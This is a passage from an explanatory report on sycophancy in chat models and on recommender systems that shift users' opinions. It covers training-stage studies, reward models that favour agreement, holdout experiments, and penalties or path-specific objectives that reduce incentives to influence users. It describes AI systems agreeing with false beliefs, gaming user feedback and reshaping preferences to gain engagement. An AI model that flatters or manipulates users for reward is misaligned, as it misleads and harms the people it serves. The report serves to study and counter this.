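How much user ratings are to blame for sycophancy depends on the stage of training at which models become sycophantic. Developers usually train a chat model in stages. *Pretraining* on a large body of text produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches it to answer requests by imitating examples. In *preference training*, the developer rewards the kinds of reply people prefer, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy.

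Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this would be true. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it with probability $p$ before preference training and $p'$ afterwards. In an idealised version of the training,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{reply agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{reply corrects}]}$$

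where $r$ is the reward for a reply and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high reward. The averages are over replies that the model would have written before preference training. Sycophancy increases if the last fraction is greater than 1.

The reward comes from a model trained on raters' choices, and optimising for it can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, and replies of the same kind are otherwise equally good. Under the standard formula for turning choices into scores, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.6/0.4)^\beta = 1.5^\beta$. An assistant that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training would then agree 27% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 65% with $\beta = 5$.

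Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the average reward of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on about 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the questions and the size of the reward gaps.

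Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured what happened in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They gave each copy three tests, on which a higher score means more sycophancy. The table shows the score before and after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
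| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the advice test, for example, scores had risen by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

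Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy in each model. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models had been trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. However, in all three models, the replies that raters preferred activated the pattern more than those they rejected. This fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, even if its effect on these models was small.

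*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) resolves part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours in 13 models from five families. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, even the base models shifted their answers towards that claim, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources.

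Giving way when a user disagreed had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The later versions generally abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2.

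These findings are compatible, because models can become sycophantic before preference training and biased ratings can still make them worse. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, preference-trained models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The smaller models may therefore have learned other people's preferences from these example answers.

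If a developer stopped training on user ratings, its assistant would probably still be somewhat sycophantic. An A/B test may not reveal this, because the old and new versions can flatter users to the same degree. To separate training from user feedback completely, the developer would also have to check whether models trained on such feedback had written the fine-tuning examples.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

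### Ratings from someone other than the user

A developer could ask someone other than the user to judge the reply. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people may be more likely to reward agreement when they rate replies to their own prompts, because they hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. The large gap for invalid moral and personal claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but the three collections also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions.

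Williams and colleagues give another reason to prefer independent raters. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it may have a profile and a long conversation that indicate what pleases each person.

Independent raters would not remove the bias entirely. They may prefer a kind reply to an accurate one even when they don't share the user's belief. Unless they see the tool's output, they can miss a failed booking as easily as the user did. They also wouldn't know whether the advice later helped, and they would have to read private conversations.

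Replacing people with a language model brings other risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded replies that validated the user's views, or penalised corrections. The researchers then selected 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the instructions emphasised the values, and in 36.9% when they suppressed them. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others. Developers should therefore test grading instructions for a bias towards agreement before training on them.

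### What developers plan to do with ratings

OpenAI kept training on ratings after the GPT-4o update. It still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

That could help with advice that pleases at first and disappoints later, but it also restores the incentive to shape users' future reactions. A user who has come to depend on an assistant may report high satisfaction for months.

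Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did their research at Meta, propose changing the preference data instead. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and separately checking cases where the user's claim is wrong. Developers could then reweight the data to avoid rewarding agreement where a correction is needed. Williams and colleagues advise against optimising for user feedback at all, though they expect companies to continue because of the financial incentives.

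## Measuring and discouraging influence on users

A developer who keeps training on user feedback can check it against judgements that the system has had less chance to influence. These judgements can come from people who have never used the system, from outsiders who read a conversation afterwards, or from the same users once they know the outcome.

### Users who never had the system

In the earlier clicks example, ten opposing articles raise a user's probability of clicking on own-side articles from 0.4 to 0.7. That user's logs don't show what the probability would have been without those articles, but it can be measured in a holdout group, whose members still click on own-side articles with probability 0.4.

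When Twitter began using machine learning to rank its main feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed, and it kept this group for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. It counted how many people in each group saw politicians' tweets between April and August 2020. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of the Liberals' tweets by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the UK, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right gained significantly more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries studied.

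These figures describe only what people saw. To find out whether it changed them, Twitter would have had to survey both groups or compare their later behaviour.

People in the holdout group were not fully isolated from the ranking either. They followed users who had ranked feeds, so they saw posts those users had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this spillover to make the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking. When a developer uses the holdout comparison to select versions, the comparison becomes weaker as an independent check.

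A holdout group has to be set up before its users are exposed to the algorithm, because users who join later are still partly influenced by it. In the X experiment, where switching the algorithm off had little effect, Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of participants had already been using it. When people newly tried the algorithm, the accounts they followed changed their chronological feeds too. After about seven weeks, those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

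A small holdout is unlikely to reveal influence on a minority of users. Suppose opposing articles harden only 2% of users, the share of gameable users in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues. The average click probability then rises from 0.4 to 0.406. If each person sees one own-side article, the average for a holdout of 10,000 people has a standard error of about 0.005, so the developer would probably miss a rise of 0.006. With 100,000 people, the standard error is about 0.0015, and the developer would probably detect the rise.

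People who have never used a chat assistant may be hard to find. A developer could instead keep some users on a version trained without user ratings. Comparing them with other users would show the influence that the ratings added, but not any flattery that both versions share.

### Readers who took no part

Someone who reads a conversation afterwards has no stake in the answer and no history with the assistant. The most useful measure is how much this reader and the user disagree about the same conversation, because feedback gaming is most likely in conversations that users liked and readers didn't. An average over all conversations would hide these cases.

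But readers lack context, so they may mark down a blunt reply that the user had asked for, or approve of advice that was wrong for reasons the user never mentioned. They are also poor at noticing slow changes. If an assistant makes someone more dependent over six months, each conversation may look harmless.

A related approach is to ask outsiders for their own advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Cheng and colleagues compared advice from language models with crowdsourced human advice and found the models more sycophantic. The human advice gives the developer a standard that doesn't depend on whether the person asking was pleased. The benchmark does not test whether outside readers notice manipulation that the user missed.

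### The same users, later

The developer can also wait and ask about outcomes, such as whether the tax office accepted the return. According to *Tailored to you*, Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But Landes and colleagues found that few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. A follow-up survey therefore has to ask whether the user took the advice before asking how it went.

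Questions about events are safer than questions about satisfaction. A user whose opinions have hardened will still hold them a month later, but can accurately report whether a refund arrived. Outcomes also depend on luck and other people, so the developer needs to compare users randomly assigned to different versions of the system.

People drop out over such a period. Gauthier and colleagues paid their participants but still lost 22.7% of those who had to change feeds and 20.9% of the others in seven weeks. The difference between these rates matters more than their size. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithm and 19.6% of those who stayed put called the investigations into Trump unacceptable. If the same difference in drop-out applied to them, about 2.3% of the people who stayed put would have dropped out had they been told to switch.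 Removing these people would lower the 19.6% to 17.7% if they all held that view, and raise it to 20.1% if none did. The effect would then lie between 5.1 and 7.5 points, so drop-out can't account for it. The researchers reached the same conclusion with a formal version of this calculation. An assistant that drove its disappointed users away could create a much larger difference in drop-out.

These later answers are safer to use as a check than as part of the reward, because the objection to hindsight discussed in connection with MONA applies to them too.

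### Rewarding what an earlier self would have clicked

A developer can also change the objective so that influencing users doesn't increase the reward. The graphical test in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) implies that a recommender has no incentive to control opinions that don't affect its reward. The developer can therefore fit a model of the user's preferences at the start, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the actual clicks. As before, the plan that hardens opinions then scores 9 and the plain plan scores 12.

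The user model has to stay frozen. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that if developers obtain the model by fitting it to past click data, as is common, a change in how people react to content also changes the predictions. The incentive to influence people may then remain. Suppose the developer refits the model after every 30 articles. The hardening plan scores 9 in the first round, but the refitted model then predicts that the user will click with probability 0.7, so the next 30 own-side articles score 21. Over two rounds the hardening plan scores 30 and the plain plan 24, so a system that optimises or is selected over both rounds will again favour the hardening plan.

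Freezing the model has its own drawback, because people also change their preferences for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits, even if he would later have questioned them. They call this *reward lock-in*. The user who discovered astronomy through a recommended article has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a frozen model keeps scoring astronomy at 0.4.

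Even a fixed model can give a system reason to change someone. In an example that Carroll and Foote's team adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him a poet even though he is miserable.

### Penalising estimated shifts

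A penalty leaves the actual clicks in the reward and subtracts something for changing the user. To apply one, the developer has to estimate preferences that nobody can observe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x$, so that the value of the item to the user is $u_t^\top x$. The estimate then takes four steps:

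1. Collect records of the lists of items that users saw and the item each user chose.
2. Assume a *choice model*, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to choose each item from a list.
3. Train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from their history. The preferences themselves are unknown, so training checks whether they predict the user's next choice through the choice model.
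4. To test a new recommender, show its list to the simulated user, draw a choice, add that to the history and repeat.

The developer can do all of this before releasing the recommender, but the predictions are trustworthy only if the records come from varied enough recommenders.

The size of a shift depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They call the second kind of change *natural preference shifts*. For either baseline, the distance is

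$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences. The distance is large if the user's present self values the chosen items and the baseline self would not have.

They tested the method on simulated users who tend to drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The penalised recommenders gave equal weight to engagement judged by current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the average totals when training used the simulated users directly:

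| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked what it showed them. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had no value. The penalty prevented most of this, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this drop as slight, though few companies would see it that way.

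A real developer would have to use the learned model of users, which the researchers also tried. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but underestimated how far the unpenalised one had shifted people. Users' preferences had moved a distance of 7.6 from where they started, and the model's estimate was 4.3. The estimate was much closer, 7.3 against a true 7.6, when the recommender had also been trained on the learned model.

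In the clicks example, the hardening plan earns 15 clicks and moves a click probability by 0.3, while the plain plan earns 12 and moves nothing. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of shift, the plain plan wins if

$$15 - 0.3\lambda < 12, \quad \text{that is, if } \lambda > 10$$

If a developer set $\lambda$ at 12 and the estimate were accurate, the hardening plan would score 11.4 and lose. If the estimate captured only 57% of the shift, the plan would score about 13 and win, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 18 to prevent that.

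The right weight also depends on how long the system can gain clicks from the change. Over 60 articles, the hardening plan brings 36 clicks and the plain plan 24, so a penalty applied once for the shift would need a weight above 40. The distance $D$ avoids this because it grows with every click gained through the shift. Measured from the initial preferences, $D$ is 6 after 30 articles, and a weight of 0.5 makes the two plans tie. A weight of 1 is enough for any number of articles, but it cancels the whole gain from the shift, which makes the objective the same as rewarding a fixed model's predictions. Any of these penalties would also apply to the astronomy lover's recommender for the same shift of 0.3.

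### Removing the reward that flows through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that doesn't require choosing a penalty weight. They call a part of the world, such as political opinions, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The developer trains the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

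Let $a$ be an action, $\bar{a}$ a default action, and $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ the user's opinions after each. Ordinary training maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, the reward for an action together with the opinions it produces. The path-specific objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\big]$$

which is the reward for the action if the user's opinions had developed as they would have under the default. If the default is the plain plan, this again gives 9 for the hardening plan and 12 for the plain one. A frozen preference model is a special case in which the default is no change at all. The developer could instead use a forecast of how opinions usually develop, or simulate them under a policy that people trust.

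The objective can also take account of changes that have already happened. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. Taking the long path gives a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path gives 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but a path-specific agent takes the long path because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Similarly, if an election hardened a user's opinions, a path-specific recommender could adapt to them, but a recommender whose model was frozen before the election could not.

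No experiment can measure this quantity beyond a single step, because the same user would have to read the articles but hold the opinions of someone who hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate it in a simulation, where a program can combine these two conditions. An A/B test on real users could not measure it without further assumptions.

They tried three versions of the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate, since winning loyalty by serving people well is legitimate. In 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping produced less drift at first but more by the end.

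The 2022 experiments on penalties and path-specific objectives used only simulated users, and none involved a live recommender or a language model. Applying these methods to a chat assistant would take more than scaling them up. The penalty method's estimator infers preferences from choices among listed items, but a chat user usually sees only one reply, so there are no rejected alternatives to learn from.

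### Which baseline is neutral

Each of these objectives compares the user with a baseline: the user at the start, the user with a random feed, or the user after some default action. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no such baseline separates legitimate from illegitimate influence in every case.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. After three, the total is 100, compared with zero for leaving him alone. Bob's original self would never want to see the theories, but his changed self always would, so no policy is best for both. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the mathematics would be identical if the example were about music lessons that a child resents at first and later loves, and many people would then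 side with the changed self.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | How it judges what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the user has at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences the user ends up with | Earlier preferences count for nothing |
| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Lock-in |
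| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have developed without the system | Can't help people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the next step alone | One step can be enough to influence someone |
| Privileged reward | By preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to declare them |
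| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A recommender trained on clicks over a long period resembles the first. Standard training on human preferences resembles the second, because raters judge a reply after they have read it and any persuasion has already worked.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own attempt at a solution. It permits a policy only if every self the user could become rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among the permitted policies, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. The first condition rules out harm to any self, but in Bob's case the only permitted policy is to do nothing. The paper suggests that developers reconsider whether to build the system when this happens.

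Even "having no system" is hard to define, because a feed has to show something, and even a random feed is not neutral. Under the rules of the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, ten of every 30 random items would come from the opposing side, enough to raise a strong-left user's click probability from 0.40 to nearly 0.7. Anyone using that feed as the baseline would count most of the hardening as natural.

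One reply is that a baseline need not be neutral to be useful. The 2022 penalty paper lists a few shifts that seem safe, without claiming to know which shifts are good, and flags large departures from them for people to examine. It accepts that some harmless recommenders will look suspicious, and it uses several baselines in case any of them is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues likewise avoid saying which opinions users ought to have, though they concede that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

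Carroll and Foote's team also partly answers its own objection. People don't need a theory of which wishes count to help friends whose wishes change, so an AI system might reach acceptable compromises even if no objective is optimal. The team suggests including users' preferences about being influenced in the model. This would respect the wishes of someone who wants to learn to like vegetables, but an assistant could influence users' preferences about influence too.

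The objection is strongest where a person's possible selves disagree, but sometimes they agree. If clicks stand for what a user wants, the user in the clicks example prefers the plain plan by 12 to 9 before hardening. The hardened self would also prefer it, by 21 to 15, because it too would rather see 30 own-side articles than start with ten opposing ones. Ordinary training picks the hardening plan only because each self judges a different part of the schedule. A developer could rule out plans like this without deciding which self is the real one.

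### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues removed the system's incentive to change users, but a system without that incentive can still change them. In the news simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift in their interests. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed each user the same topics more often.

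Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove it. The assumption fails if the articles that most interest a user happen to be the ones that would radicalise that user. A recommender could then radicalise people just by predicting their interests well, and a path-specific objective would not discourage this.

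Training only for the next click does not solve this either. The 2024 paper gives the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but makes people trust the recommendations less, an effect that one-step training does not take into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, although these can bring back the incentive to change users.

Accidental influence doesn't show up in the objective, so developers have to look for it in the users. In the news simulation, a holdout group that started early enough would reveal the drift whether or not the drift helped the recommender meet its objective.
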